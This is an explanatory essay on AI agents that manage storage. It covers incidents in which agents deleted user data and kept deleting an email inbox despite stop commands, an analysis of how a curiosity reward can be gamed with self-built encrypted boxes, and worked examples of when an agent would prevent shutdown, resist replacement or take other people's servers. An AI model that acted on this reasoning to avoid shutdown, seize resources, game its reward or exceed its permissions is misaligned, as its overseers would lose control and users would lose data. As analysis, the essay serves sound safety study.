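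These tests concern edits in a coding project, so they do not show whether a model would confuse a temporary folder with a user's personal folder, as Sol apparently did. The training also used simulated users much like those in the tests, so part of the improvement may come from practice at this exercise.

OpenAI looked for a wider range of problems by having GPT-5.5 and Sol each continue from the opening parts of its staff's coding sessions, while another model simulated the computer's responses. An automated monitor rated the results for severity from 0 to 4. Level 3 is behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. Sol reached level 3 more often than GPT-5.5, although OpenAI calls the absolute rates low. Level 3 also includes acts such as disabling a monitoring system, so Sol's higher rate does not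 necessarily mean that it deleted data more often.

Level 4 applies only when the behaviour is part of a broader misaligned plan, and OpenAI has not observed Level 4 behaviour from Sol. This fits the view that the deletions were errors and overreach, though that finding depends on a monitor that judges plans largely from the model's written reasoning. The simulation was fairly realistic. When a judge model had to pick the real session from a pair, it wrongly chose the simulated one 42% of the time, and random guessing would give 50%.

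OpenAI reports that its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

Anthropic uses a broader category, "reckless" actions, for cases in which a model ignores a safety limit that is stated or that common sense implies, according to the summary *Reckless Agentic Behavior*. The agent at PocketOS had a stated limit, while Tassos could reasonably have expected the rest of his drive to be off limits as a matter of common sense.

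### When an agent shortens its own memory

Agents also have to save space in their own working memory. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. During a long job the window fills up with the user's instructions, the agent's notes and the output of every command it has run. Many agents deal with this through *context compaction*:

1. The conversation approaches the length limit.
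2. A model writes a summary of the older part.
3. The software replaces the older part with the summary.
4. The agent carries on from the summary and any recent messages that remain.

The agent no longer acts on anything the summary omits, unless the software keeps a copy elsewhere and reloads it. OpenAI describes GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as its first model trained for compaction, which lets it work on a single task over millions of tokens (the short pieces of text a model processes).

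Compaction is a form of lossy compression, and the lost part may be an instruction. Suppose the operator tells the storage manager to free as much space as possible but never to touch the contracts folder. After several hours, the agent has 200,000 tokens of text, and a summary cuts this to 4,000. The summary may leave out the sentence about contracts because the agent has obeyed it and nothing has happened to that folder, even though dropping those ten or so tokens saves almost nothing. The goal of freeing space is likely to survive because it comes up at every step. The agent would then pursue the same goal without the exception, although its program and trained weights had not changed.

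Something like this may have happened to Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, in February 2026. She was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform, to sort her email. In a post that Willison reproduces, she says she asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and she says the agent lost her original instruction in the process.

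The agent began deleting old messages. Yue wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01 pm, "Stop don't do anything" a minute later and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the agent continued. One of the comments in its commands was "Keep looping until we clear everything old". She reportedly had to end the program on the Mac mini where it was running (AI Incident Database, *Incident 1542*, 2026). The agent deleted more than 200 emails, according to TechBriefly (2026). Afterwards it acknowledged that it had violated her instruction and saved a new rule in its memory against bulk email operations without explicit approval.

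Yue's explanation is plausible, since the same instruction worked on an inbox that was presumably too small to need compaction. But the large inbox may have differed in other ways, and CoClaw points out that OpenClaw's product documents do not independently confirm that compaction caused the loss. Another user suggested that the agent had standing instructions to be proactive. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that Yue replied that she had already deleted all such instructions she could find. She added that she might have missed one and had not yet figured that part out.

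Compaction also cannot fully explain why the agent kept going. A lost instruction could explain the first deletion, but Yue sent her stop messages while the deletions were under way. The software may not have passed them to the model until a series of commands had finished, or the model may have received them and carried on. The public record does not show which happened. It also does not show the agent trying to prevent Yue from shutting it down, which would be much stronger evidence of a goal to keep running.

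Anyone with a copy of the inbox could test Yue's explanation by running the job again and restoring her instruction after each compaction. If the agent then waited for approval, the lost instruction was probably the cause. Repeating the job many times, with different instructions and inboxes of different sizes, would also show how often compaction drops a restriction.

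## What would an agent rewarded for compression progress do?

An operator could reward the storage manager for *compression progress* instead of free space. Compression progress is the number of bits saved when a better compressor re-encodes the same data. Deleting files or attaching an empty disk would earn nothing, because neither improves the compressor. In *Driven by Compression Progress*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2008) proposes this kind of reward and argues that an agent seeking it would explore its surroundings, do science and make art.

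### How the reward works

The agent has a controller, which chooses its actions, and a compressor, which looks for regularities in everything the agent has seen and done. They work together as follows:

1. The agent stores its complete history h, including its observations, actions and rewards.
2. It measures C(p_old, h), the number of bits that the current compressor needs to reproduce the history. This count includes the compressor's own program.
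3. A learning algorithm looks for a better compressor, p_new. For example, it might train a neural network to predict some of the data from the rest.
4. The agent receives a reward equal to the number of bits saved:

reward = C(p_old, h) − C(p_new, h)

5. The controller learns which actions tend to lead to such rewards.

Suppose the history takes 5,000,000 bits with the old compressor. The new one uses a newly discovered pattern, which adds 20,000 bits to its program but shortens the rest by 520,000, so the total falls to 4,500,000 and the reward is 500,000 bits.

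The formula uses the same history for both compressors. If it used only the latest data for each, the agent could raise its score by deleting data between the two measurements.

Schmidhuber expects an agent with this reward to do science, because a scientific law is a short description of many observations. Once an agent has worked out the law of gravity, it no longer has to record the path of each falling apple in full. The reward also gives it a reason to run experiments that might reveal further laws. He explains art in a similar way. According to *Driven by Compression Progress*, many artists combine familiar things so that the observer notices a regularity they share, and the whole then takes fewer bits to describe than the parts did separately. He also uses the idea to explain why he grinned while learning to juggle three balls.

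Most of these examples are anecdotes. Schmidhuber suggests testing the theory by asking people to predict sequences of events and report how rewarding they find it, to see whether the reward peaks when their predictions are improving fastest. He also cites experiments in which a curiosity reward helped artificial agents collect ordinary rewards sooner. Those experiments are evidence that curiosity helps agents learn, but they don't show what a very capable agent would do if compression progress were its only goal.

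### The dark room and the noisy television

*Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (Schmidhuber, 2007) explains why the reward is for compression progress and not for compressibility itself. An agent with a camera could make its observations extremely compressible by staying in a dark room. Every image would be the same, so a few bits could describe hours of video. An agent rewarded for compressibility would have no reason to leave.

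Rewarding surprise leads to the opposite problem. Random static on a television is impossible to predict, however long the agent watches. Each new image carries a lot of information in the usual mathematical sense, so an agent rewarded for surprise would keep watching even though it learned nothing.

Schmidhuber's first curious systems, in 1990, had this weakness. Their reward was proportional to their prediction errors, on the optimistic assumption that a large error meant there was something to learn. In 1991 he changed the reward to depend on improvements in the predictor and added a second network that learned to forecast how much the predictor would change. Static produced large errors but had little lasting effect on the predictor, and the second network could learn this.

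An agent rewarded for compression progress would get almost no reward from sitting in a dark room or watching static. The dark room soon has nothing left to compress, and no compressor can shrink the static. Schmidhuber compares this to choosing a song. A listener wants an unfamiliar song with a pattern they can pick up, not one they have just heard ten times or one so strange that it sounds like noise.

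### Boxes that encrypt zeros

Schmidhuber presented the idea at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. The New Atlantis' *Continuing coverage of the 2009 Singularity Summit*, written live, reports him saying that the change in the number of bits saved is what matters. According to Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum*, he proposed the gain in compression of sensory data as the best and most moral utility function for an AI.

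During a Q&A, the AI alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested that an agent rewarded for compression progress would build devices instead of doing science. The devices would generate a secret key, use it to encrypt a very regular stream of data, and later reveal the key.

Suppose a box encrypts 1,000,000 zeros with a random 128-bit key and shows the agent the result. The encrypted string looks random, so the compressor has to store all 1,000,000 bits. Then the box reveals the key. The agent can now reproduce the whole string from the key and a decryption program of about 10,000 bits. The description shrinks from 1,000,000 bits to about 10,100, so the agent receives a reward of about 989,900 bits.

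The next box earns the agent even more, about 999,900 bits, because it already has the decryption program and only needs to add another 128-bit key. After 1,000 boxes it would have collected nearly a billion bits of reward while learning only that each box contained zeros.

Each time the compressor improves, the agent earns a reward equal to the number of bits saved. Its total lifetime reward is therefore the number of bits its observations take up when they first arrive, minus the number they take up at the end. The boxes do so well because this total is highest for data that are as hard as possible to compress at first and as easy as possible later. The table's figures for falling objects are invented for illustration.

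| 1,000,000 bits of observations | Size on arrival | Size after learning | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A familiar dark room | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| Random static | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Falling objects, before the agent finds the law | 600,000 | 200,000 | 400,000 |
| Falling objects, after it has found the law | 200,000 | 200,000 | 0 |
| Encrypted zeros, after the first box | 1,000,000 | about 100 | about 999,900 |

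If the compressor can always store data uncompressed, no observation can yield more than about one bit of reward for each bit observed. The boxes come within about 0.01% of that limit. Real measurements yield less because the compressor already exploits some of their regularities and can never compress some of their noise.

*Unforeseen maximum* says that the boxes would score much higher than art and science on the stated goal, but much lower on what Schmidhuber considered good. This is an extremal Goodhart failure, because compression progress goes along with understanding in ordinary situations but not at its maximum. Yudkowsky returned to the example in a 2016 talk at Stanford, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published as *AI Alignment*. He argued more broadly that people cannot search all the options open to a machine, so the best option they think of may be far from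 the one that scores highest.

### Why an ideal compressor would earn nothing

A program of about 10,100 bits could print the encrypted string even before the box revealed the key, so the string's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest such program, was low from the start. An ideal compressor would find that program immediately, and revealing the key would not help it compress the string further.

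Real compressors have limited computing time. There are about 3.4 × 10^38 possible 128-bit keys, and a machine trying a trillion per second would need about 10^19 years to try them all. There is a reward only because the compressor cannot do this search. Schmidhuber's framework explicitly assumes a limited compressor, since no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity.

Science, like the boxes, is rewarding only because the agent's compressor is not ideal. An ideal compressor would find the law of gravity as soon as the data contained enough evidence for it. Some ordinary data also hide their regularity. Schmidhuber gives the example of the digits of pi, which look random if a program only counts which digits tend to follow which, although a very short program can print them all. A designer who removed the reward for boxes by making the compressor ideal would therefore also remove the reward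 for discovery.

### Does the objection hold?

An agent that builds a box still makes compression progress when the key appears, even though it knew the key was coming. Knowing that a string will become compressible does not reveal how to compress it. The agent lacks the key's 128 bits until they appear, and its reward depends on the length of the description, not on whether the outcome surprised it. If the agent chose the key itself, its compressor could use the key immediately, because the agent's own actions are part of its history. This is why Yudkowsky's boxes generate their keys internally.

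The agent also has to learn or work out that building boxes will earn it reward. An agent that learns only by trial and error might never build an encryption device by chance, and the delay between building the box and receiving the reward would make the connection harder to learn. Schmidhuber acknowledges that such delays can be a heavy burden on the learning algorithm. An agent that can plan could work out the strategy without trying it first, so tests of a weaker agent might show only healthy curiosity.

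A stronger reply to Yudkowsky is that later boxes may earn no reward because they may not improve the compressor. The figure of 999,900 bits for each later box assumes that the old compressor still stores the encrypted string in full after the key appears. But the formula tests the old and new compressors on the same history, which by then includes the key. If the old compressor already tries every key it has seen, it will shrink the string without further learning, so the two measurements will be equal and the reward will be zero.

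On this reading, the agent would soon stop getting any reward from identical boxes. It could then use a different encryption method in each one, so that the compressor had to learn a new decryption program each time and each box again gave a reward of about 989,900 bits. This reward would also disappear if the compressor could recognise and run any decryption program the boxes revealed. The objection therefore depends on the details of the compressor, which Schmidhuber deliberately leaves open.

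The effort of making encrypted data is unlikely to keep the agent doing science for long. A short program on an ordinary computer could generate keys, encrypt zeros and display the results, so the agent would not need to build a physical device. Science might bring more reward at first, while the agent still has easy patterns to learn. But each law brings a large reward only once, and later discoveries may need expensive instruments. Schmidhuber says that a curious agent will turn away from data that take more effort to make compressible than other data do. That rule favours the encrypted zeros, since a string is easy to decrypt once the key is available.

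Penalizing computing time would not help much either. One version of Schmidhuber's measure adds the logarithm of the running time to the program's length, so halving the time counts the same as shortening the program by one bit. If decrypting the string took 1,000 times as long as copying it, the penalty would be only about 10 bits.

The theory has no rule against making data in order to decode them, though a defender could also call that cheating. Agents get reward under it for "finding or creating" regularities they can learn, and Schmidhuber's examples include physicists who design experiments and artists who paint pictures. To exclude the boxes, a designer would need another standard for which regularities are worth learning.

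### Adding an ordinary reward

Schmidhuber is more cautious in his papers than in Arbital's account of his talk. He writes that the real goal of many systems is to solve problems set from outside, and he allows the agent's reward to be the sum of an external reward and a curiosity reward. He also explicitly sets aside the possibility that curiosity is harmful.

The external reward prevents box-building only if it is large enough. Suppose the agent can observe 100,000 bits per second, so that each box takes about ten seconds. In an hour it could complete 360 boxes and earn about 360 million bits of curiosity reward. If useful work earned 10,000 points an hour and each bit counted as one point, the boxes would earn 36,000 times as much as the work. The operator would have to value each bit at less than 1/36,000 of a point for the work to earn more. At that rate, discovering the law of falling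 objects in the table would earn only about 11 points, so the agent would have little reason to do science either.

Even a small curiosity reward could lead to box-building when the agent has no other work. Schmidhuber describes curiosity as taking over when there is no external reward or no known way to increase it.

The problem disappears if the agent receives only the external reward and uses compression as a means to it. It would study its surroundings when this helped with its task, and a box full of zeros would not help. Schmidhuber says that an ideal learning system could discover the value of curiosity this way. He builds curiosity into the reward because a system with limited computing power might take far too long to discover it, especially if external rewards are rare. Yudkowsky's objection therefore applies much more strongly to compression progress as a final goal than to compression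 as a tool.

### Predicting where progress remains

An agent with limited time also has to decide which data are worth studying before it has studied them. In *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) investigate whether past progress can guide this choice. In slides for a related position paper, *Position*, they define interestingness as the compression progress an agent can expect from continuing to engage with something.

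The analysis uses time-bounded complexity, K^r(x), which is the length of the shortest program that prints a string x within r steps. As r increases, slower programs become available, so K^r(x) either stays the same or drops. Each drop represents a breakthrough, and the time since the last drop represents stagnation.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber prove that, under two common assumptions about how strings arise, the chance of another breakthrough falls exponentially as stagnation continues. They measure stagnation by the extra complexity of the models considered since the last breakthrough. Apart from a correction that depends on the length of the data, each additional bit of complexity halves the chance, so ten more bits reduce it about a thousandfold. The size and number of earlier breakthroughs hardly matter compared with how recent the last one was.

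The amount of further progress to expect depends on what we assume about how the data was produced. If we assume that random typing produces a program, which then prints the data, we should expect much more progress than if we assume that it produces the data directly. We should expect about 2,500 times as much when the shortest description found so far is 100 bits longer than the complexity already searched. A third assumption, which treats slow programs as unlikely, predicts almost no further progress.

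The proofs use a time scale that grows faster than any computable function, so the running times involved are mostly impossible in practice. To check whether the pattern appears at realistic scales, Herrmann and Schmidhuber ran every short program on three very simple types of computer (about 120 million, 34 million and 2.3 billion programs respectively) for up to 100,000 steps each. Recent progress again predicted further progress, although the third assumption was less pessimistic than in the theory. The programs were tiny, so the experiments are only weak evidence about large learning systems.

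Herrmann and Schmidhuber say that a new object is most interesting when it allows a shorter description of data the agent already has, or when those data allow a shorter description of the object. Yudkowsky's boxes closely fit the first case, because the key arrives after the encrypted string and allows a shorter description of it.

But their theorems do not answer the objection. K^r counts the time needed to run a program but not the time needed to find it. A program that contains the right key can print the encrypted zeros quickly, so K^r is low for this string even when r is fairly small and nobody knows the key. The box is rewarding because the key is hard to find, and K^r does not measure that difficulty.

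The theorems also concern strings that arise at random, while the agent would build its boxes to produce an unusual kind of string. Herrmann and Schmidhuber note that strings with late breakthroughs exist but are rare under their assumptions. If the agent treated a series of boxes as one source of data, following the advice to pursue recent progress would even lead it to continue, because the last key would always be recent.

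### Why the archive keeps growing

Schmidhuber calls the agent's data "holy" because they are its only basis for learning about the world, and he advises, "If you can store the data, do not throw it away!" An agent that deletes old observations gives up possible rewards, because a law it discovers next year may shorten records it made today.

He considers storing everything realistic. At 100,000 bits per second, roughly the rate of a film at reasonable resolution, a human lifetime of 3 × 10^9 seconds produces 3 × 10^14 bits. That is about 37,500 GB, or 38 disks the size of the storage manager's. He estimates that half the capacity of a human brain would be enough.

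For the storage manager, the same rate would mean about 1.1 GB of new data a day. Its 200 GB of free space would last about six months if it kept the raw data, and about five years if it could compress the data to a tenth of their size. Better compression delays when the disk fills up, but every new observation that the agent can't predict perfectly still adds to the archive. The agent also needs more computing power as its history grows, because it has to run each new compressor on the entire history to determine the reward. Schmidhuber lists finding a way to measure progress that takes less computation as future work.

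The boxes would take up much less storage if the agent kept only the compressed version of its history. At one box every ten seconds, the keys would add about 140 kilobytes a day. The agent's reward would instead depend on how many bits it could observe per second and how long it kept running, since the formula adds up rewards over its lifetime. But if the agent followed Schmidhuber's advice to keep the raw history, even a record of encrypted zeros would eventually fill the disk. The agent would then have to delete old data, stop recording or find more storage.

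## When would more storage, more computing power or continued operation serve the goal?

An agent whose disk is full has a reason to find more storage, even if nobody rewards it for having storage, because it needs the room to continue its work. In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that almost any highly capable AI system would have similar reasons to acquire resources and keep itself running. The argument applies to some storage managers but not others, depending on exactly what the operator tells them to achieve, and one similar-sounding instruction even gives the agent a reason to delete itself.

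### Omohundro's and Bostrom's argument

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) recounts Omohundro's argument using a machine that always takes the action it predicts will lead to the most paperclips. If it predicts that the world would contain fewer paperclips without it, it has a reason to protect itself. It also has a reason to keep its present goal, because a machine with a different goal would make fewer paperclips. And it has a reason to gather materials, energy and computing power, because it can use them to make more. Omohundro called these tendencies "basic AI drives", although the machine needs no separate urge to do any of these things.

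In 2012 Bostrom developed this into the instrumental convergence thesis. He infers that many intelligent agents will probably pursue survival and resources, because these would help with so many final goals. Much of the later dispute is about that inference.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares point out that a weak chess player cannot predict a strong program's next move but can confidently predict that the program will win. They are answering some critics' objection that nobody can predict what a machine much more intelligent than people will do. Similarly, an operator might not foresee whether a storage manager would rent a server or borrow an idle one, but could still predict that it would end up with more computing power if this helped it save space.

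### Three storage managers

Suppose a company sends the storage manager new files every day. The agent compresses them, saving 10 GB a day, then passes them on to another server. Its goal is to maximise the total gigabytes it saves over 365 days, and it learns that the operator plans to stop it after day 30.

If the agent accepts being stopped after 30 days, it saves 300 GB at 10 GB a day. If it spends day 1 preventing the stop, it saves nothing that day but works for the remaining 364 days and saves 3,640 GB, about twelve times as much. An agent that chooses whichever option saves more will therefore prevent the stop, even though its goal doesn't include survival.

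Now suppose the operator asks for one archive, made with a particular compressor on the existing disk, and the job takes ten days. Once the agent has finished the archive and checked that every file can be restored, nothing it does later can improve the result, so it has no reason to prevent the planned stop. If the job took 40 days, the agent would have a reason to delay the stop by ten days, but no longer. It would also have a reason to delay the stop if the operator asked for the smallest possible archive, because it could never prove that it had finished.

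A third storage manager has to minimise the number of bytes on its disk, including its own program, while keeping every file recoverable. Suppose the program takes up 2 GB and the operator keeps a separate copy of the decompression software. After the agent compresses the 800 GB of files to 500 GB, the disk holds 502 GB, and the agent can reach 500 GB by deleting itself. It has to do this last, because deleting itself on day 1 would leave the files uncompressed. If new files kept arriving that only the agent could shrink, it would do better to keep running, since one day's work saves more than the 2 GB its program takes up.

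### What tips the balance

The first storage manager has a reason to prevent the stop because it can keep adding to its score after day 30. If the operator counted only the first 30 days, accepting the stop would still yield 300 GB, while preventing it would yield 290 GB.

A goal can also cover the whole year but give less weight to later days. If each day's savings count for at least about 8% less than the previous day's, the agent does slightly better by accepting the stop. If they count for only 5% less, it does clearly better by preventing the stop.

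The attempt might also fail. If the agent loses only the day it spends on a failed attempt, trying to prevent the stop is worthwhile whenever the chance of success is above 1 in 335, or about 0.3%, because the agent risks one day's work to gain another 335. If the operator responds to a failed attempt by switching the agent off at the end of day 1, the chance has to be above 8%. If the attempt is certain to succeed but the operator subtracts a penalty from the score, accepting the stop is the better choice only when the penalty exceeds 3,340 GB.

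An agent that doesn't know about the stop has no reason to act against it, but a slight suspicion could give it one. If the agent thinks there is a 1% chance that someone will stop it after day 30, and one day's work would reliably prevent this, it gives up 10 GB by doing that work and gains 33.5 GB on average.

Whether the agent has a reason to keep running also depends on what it expects to happen after it stops. Suppose the operator plans to replace it with a program that saves 12 GB a day. If the goal is to maximise the company's total savings, accepting the replacement yields 300 + 335 × 12 = 4,320 GB, which is more than the agent could save by staying. If the goal counts only what this agent saves, the new program's savings add nothing, and the agent still has a reason to prevent the replacement. Omohundro's argument for self-preservation depends on the same condition, because the machine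 protects itself only if it predicts that fewer paperclips would be made without it.

### More memory and computing power

Extra memory and computing power usually bring diminishing returns. The compressor cmix, for example, uses about three times the memory the Hutter Prize allows, but its archive of the Wikipedia extract is only about 2% smaller than the record-holding program's, though the two programs also differ in other ways. The next table uses invented figures in which each doubling of memory saves half as much space as the previous one. The last column applies if the operator deducts 0.2 GB from the score for each extra gigabyte of memory.

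| Working memory | Size of archive | Saved by the last doubling | Charge for the last doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 GB | 520 GB | | |
| 20 GB | 500 GB | 20 GB | 2 GB |
| 40 GB | 490 GB | 10 GB | 4 GB |
| 80 GB | 485 GB | 5 GB | 8 GB |
| 160 GB | 482.5 GB | 2.5 GB | 16 GB |

With the charge, the agent does best to stop at 40 GB of memory. Without it, the agent always gains a little from doubling its memory again, even though all further doublings together would save less than 2.5 GB. Diminishing returns therefore limit how much the agent gains from resources, but they don't by themselves give it a reason to stop acquiring them. A small charge does, as long as the agent can't avoid it.

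The three storage managers have different uses for each resource:

| Goal | Running past the planned stop | More memory or computing power | More storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise the gigabytes saved in a year | Helps greatly | Helps until the agent has fully compressed each day's files | Helps only as working space |
| Compress one archive within fixed limits | Does not help once the archive is finished | Does not help if the job already fits the limits | Does not help if the job already fits the limits |
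| Minimise all bytes on the disk, including the agent | Helps only while there are files to shrink | Helps while the agent is compressing, if it takes up no space on the disk | Helps if the agent can move files off the disk |

### When will an agent take resources from others?

Benson-Tilsen and Soares turned the argument about resources into a mathematical model. Their model divides the world into regions, each of which can be in various states. The agent has a stock of resources to spend on actions in any region, and some actions produce more resources. Its utility is the sum of the values it assigns to the final state of each region, and it always follows the best strategy available.

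"Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" considers a region whose state doesn't affect the agent's utility, and calls a series of actions there a "cheap lunch" if it pays back all the resources it uses. The paper proves that if a cheap lunch would produce enough resources for the agent to do better elsewhere than it possibly could without them, every optimal strategy involves taking resources from that region.

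In one example, the world is made of bits. An agent can permanently destroy a bit to get one unit of energy, and it can spend one unit to change a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. Suppose the agent doesn't care about a region containing 1010 but wants as many 1s as possible in another region containing 0000. Its best strategy is to destroy all four bits in the first region and use the energy to turn the second into 1111.

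Benson-Tilsen and Soares show that an agent may take other people's property even if it cares about what happens to it. Let Δu be the largest difference that the state of a region can make to the agent's utility. If the resources taken from the region would improve the result elsewhere by more than Δu, every optimal strategy takes them. For example, suppose the storage manager could save 20 GB more by using another department's server as working space. If its goal treats the worst possible disruption to that department as equal to a loss of 5 GB, it will use the server. If the goal treats the disruption as equal to a loss of 30 GB, their theorem does not imply that it will.

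The model predicts that powerful systems will trade and cooperate only while this brings in more than taking resources by force or other means, whereas other writers had suggested that such systems would prefer to cooperate. It also counts against the suggestion that a powerful system would ignore people because resources are so plentiful elsewhere. Cheap cloud storage gives the storage manager no reason to leave the other department's idle server alone if it can use both.

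Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that the theorems are mathematically easy and will seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious. The theorems assume that the agent maximises a utility function perfectly, which no practical system can do in a realistic environment. The agent is placed outside the world it acts on, so the model can represent it being switched off only in a rather artificial way.

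### Counting the goals that favour staying on

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) studies being switched off more directly. It uses a Markov decision process, a model in which an agent chooses actions to move between a finite number of states and receives a reward that depends on its current state. The paper examines which policy would be best under many different reward functions, rather than assuming a particular goal.

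They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. For a state s and a discount factor γ, the definition is:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average, over reward functions R, of [V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V\*(s, γ) is the most reward the agent can collect under R starting from s, when each later step counts γ times as much as the one before. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent cannot control the state it starts in. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into an average per step.

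Suppose the storage manager can move from its starting state to *Off* or *Running*. If it moves to *Off*, it stays there forever. From *Running*, it can move to *Compress* or to *Index*, where it builds a search index of the archive, and it stays forever in whichever one it chooses.

If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the power of *Off* is 1/2, because the agent receives a single random reward at every step, which averages 1/2. The power of *Running* is 2/3, because the agent can choose the better of two rewards, and the larger of two such numbers averages 2/3.

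Now suppose the agent wants the highest average reward in the long run, so that only its final state matters. There are six ways to assign rewards of 10, 5 and 0 to the three possible final states:

| *Off* | *Compress* | *Index* | Best choice at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Switch off |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Switch off |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Keep running |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Keep running |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Keep running |
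| 0 | 5 | 10 | Keep running |

Continuing to run is best in four of the six cases because of a symmetry. Whenever *Off* has the highest reward, swapping its reward with that of *Compress* produces a case in which the agent should keep running, and no two of these swaps produce the same case. Running must therefore be best in at least as many cases as switching off. Swapping with *Index* instead produces a second set of cases in which running is best, so there are twice as many here.

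Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this. If one set of an agent's options contains a copy of another set, with the states relabelled, then for any reward function, at least as many ways of rearranging the rewards among the states favour the larger set as favour the smaller. Since being switched off usually leaves an agent with a single state, they conclude that optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown. The shutdown result assumes that the agent maximises average reward over unlimited time. An agent that cared only about the next step would compare the rewards of *Off* and *Running*, and half of all reward functions would favour each.

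The theorem does not contradict the three worked examples, because it is about most reward functions, and each storage manager has one particular reward function that may be an exception. The agent that gains by deleting itself has one of the minority of reward functions for which *Off* is better. The agent that has finished its archive gets the same score whatever happens next, and such ties are not counted in the theorem.

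Seeking power is also not always optimal. Turner and colleagues give an environment in which one route leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3, but the route to the less powerful state is best for two thirds of reward functions.

### What do the counts say about a real agent?

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that we can learn little from such counts about how any given agent will behave, because an agent acts on the values it actually has. He uses himself as an example. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, and he is not likely to rob her just because someone could swap these numbers. Adding blackmail and murder to his options would greatly increase the number of rearrangements that favour a crime, but it would hardly make him more dangerous. He argues that the same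 holds for an AI system that has learned its values from reasonably good training.

Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this. They note that designers try to choose good reward functions, which makes some much likelier than others, but warn that it may still be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. A defender can add that the goals people give machines may favour staying on more often than random goals do. Companies tend to ask for more savings, sales or output, and an agent can usually provide more of these by running for longer. This argument is stronger than the count, but it depends on evidence about the goals people choose, which the theorem does not provide.

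Thorstad also shows that the count depends on how the designer divides the world into states. He proposes replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland had ten states and the storage manager could otherwise end up only in *Compress* or *Index*, ten twelfths of the reward assignments would favour Dreamland, and the theorem would imply that most agents would choose to enter it.

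A defender could accept this, but then the danger would be easy to remedy. They could instead reply that no sensible goal distinguishes between one sheep and the next, so an agent would value all the Dreamland states about equally and treat them much like being switched off. This seems right, and it fits the example of the first storage manager, which saves nothing in any of the ten states. But as Thorstad points out, a defender who gives this reply gives up the counting argument. The prediction that the agent will avoid Dreamland then depends on the content of its goal, as in the worked examples.

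An AI system that avoids shutdown would not necessarily take over resources. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents that value future rewards almost as much as immediate ones will tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. By their definition, a storage manager also gains power when its operator gives it a better compressor, and an agent whose goal is to help people would seek power to do so.

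### Agents that are not optimal

Real systems rarely find the best policy, so a theorem about optimal policies might not apply to them. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition called retargetability. A decision procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes, A, to another, B, if a single way of swapping its settings turns every setting that favours A into one that favours B. If there are n such swaps and they all lead to different settings, at least n times as many settings favour B as favour A. For a storage manager that picks the best of 100 final states, 99 of which require it to stay on, at least 99 times as many goals favour staying on as favour *Off*.

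Turner and Tadepalli's main example is Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player explores rooms and collects treasure. The first room contains a key, and a sword lies a few rooms away. If the key's reward is higher than the sword's, an agent may stay in the first room. Swapping the rewards makes it go for the sword, but only if it explores well enough to have found the sword during training. DQN, a learning system from 2015, never leaves the first room whatever the rewards are, so changing them can't retarget it. Go-Explore, published in 2021, explores far more widely. They therefore expect better training methods to produce agents that are easier to retarget, and hence more inclined to seek power.

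Whether a storage manager prevents a planned shutdown also depends on what it can do. A program that can only run a compressor cannot prevent one, even if its goal is to maximise savings over a year. An agent with the same goal might prevent the shutdown if it can also edit the server's schedule.

A drawback of the wider theorem is that it covers procedures that hardly count as seeking anything. Turner and Tadepalli include a rule that picks a final state at random. In the small graph, a storage manager following this rule would keep running two thirds of the time. Omohundro predicted that AI systems would protect themselves, but this storage manager would do nothing to protect itself if the operator reached for the off switch.

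Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, which he and Tadepalli cite in a footnote, argues that a reward changes a network during training but does not ensure that the network will pursue reward in new situations. If so, counting reward functions is not the same as counting the goals that trained systems might have. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that different rewards would probably still instil different goals, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would change their priorities, but they describe this as speculation.

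Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to cover trained agents in 2023. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out their argument as follows:

1. An agent learns a reward function that produces the best possible behaviour in every state it visits during training.
2. Many reward functions fit that training equally well, because they differ only in states the agent has never visited. The argument treats all of them as equally likely.
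3. After training, the agent reaches a new state in which it can shut down or continue to other unvisited states. At least one of these is a state that it can keep returning to.
4. For any reward function that favours shutting down, swapping the reward for being off with the reward for that state gives an equally likely function. If the agent gives enough weight to the future, the new function favours continuing.

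The more such states there are, the less likely the agent is to shut down. Suppose a developer trains the storage manager on thousands of disks and never schedules a stop. In training, an agent whose only goal is to save as much space as possible would behave exactly like one that also complies with stops, so the developer can't tell from the training scores which of the two they have built.

Thorstad rejects the assumption in step 2 that all these reward functions are equally likely. Modern systems learn general features of situations and apply them to cases they have never seen. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino one. A storage manager trained to respect its operator's other instructions would probably also respect an instruction to stop.

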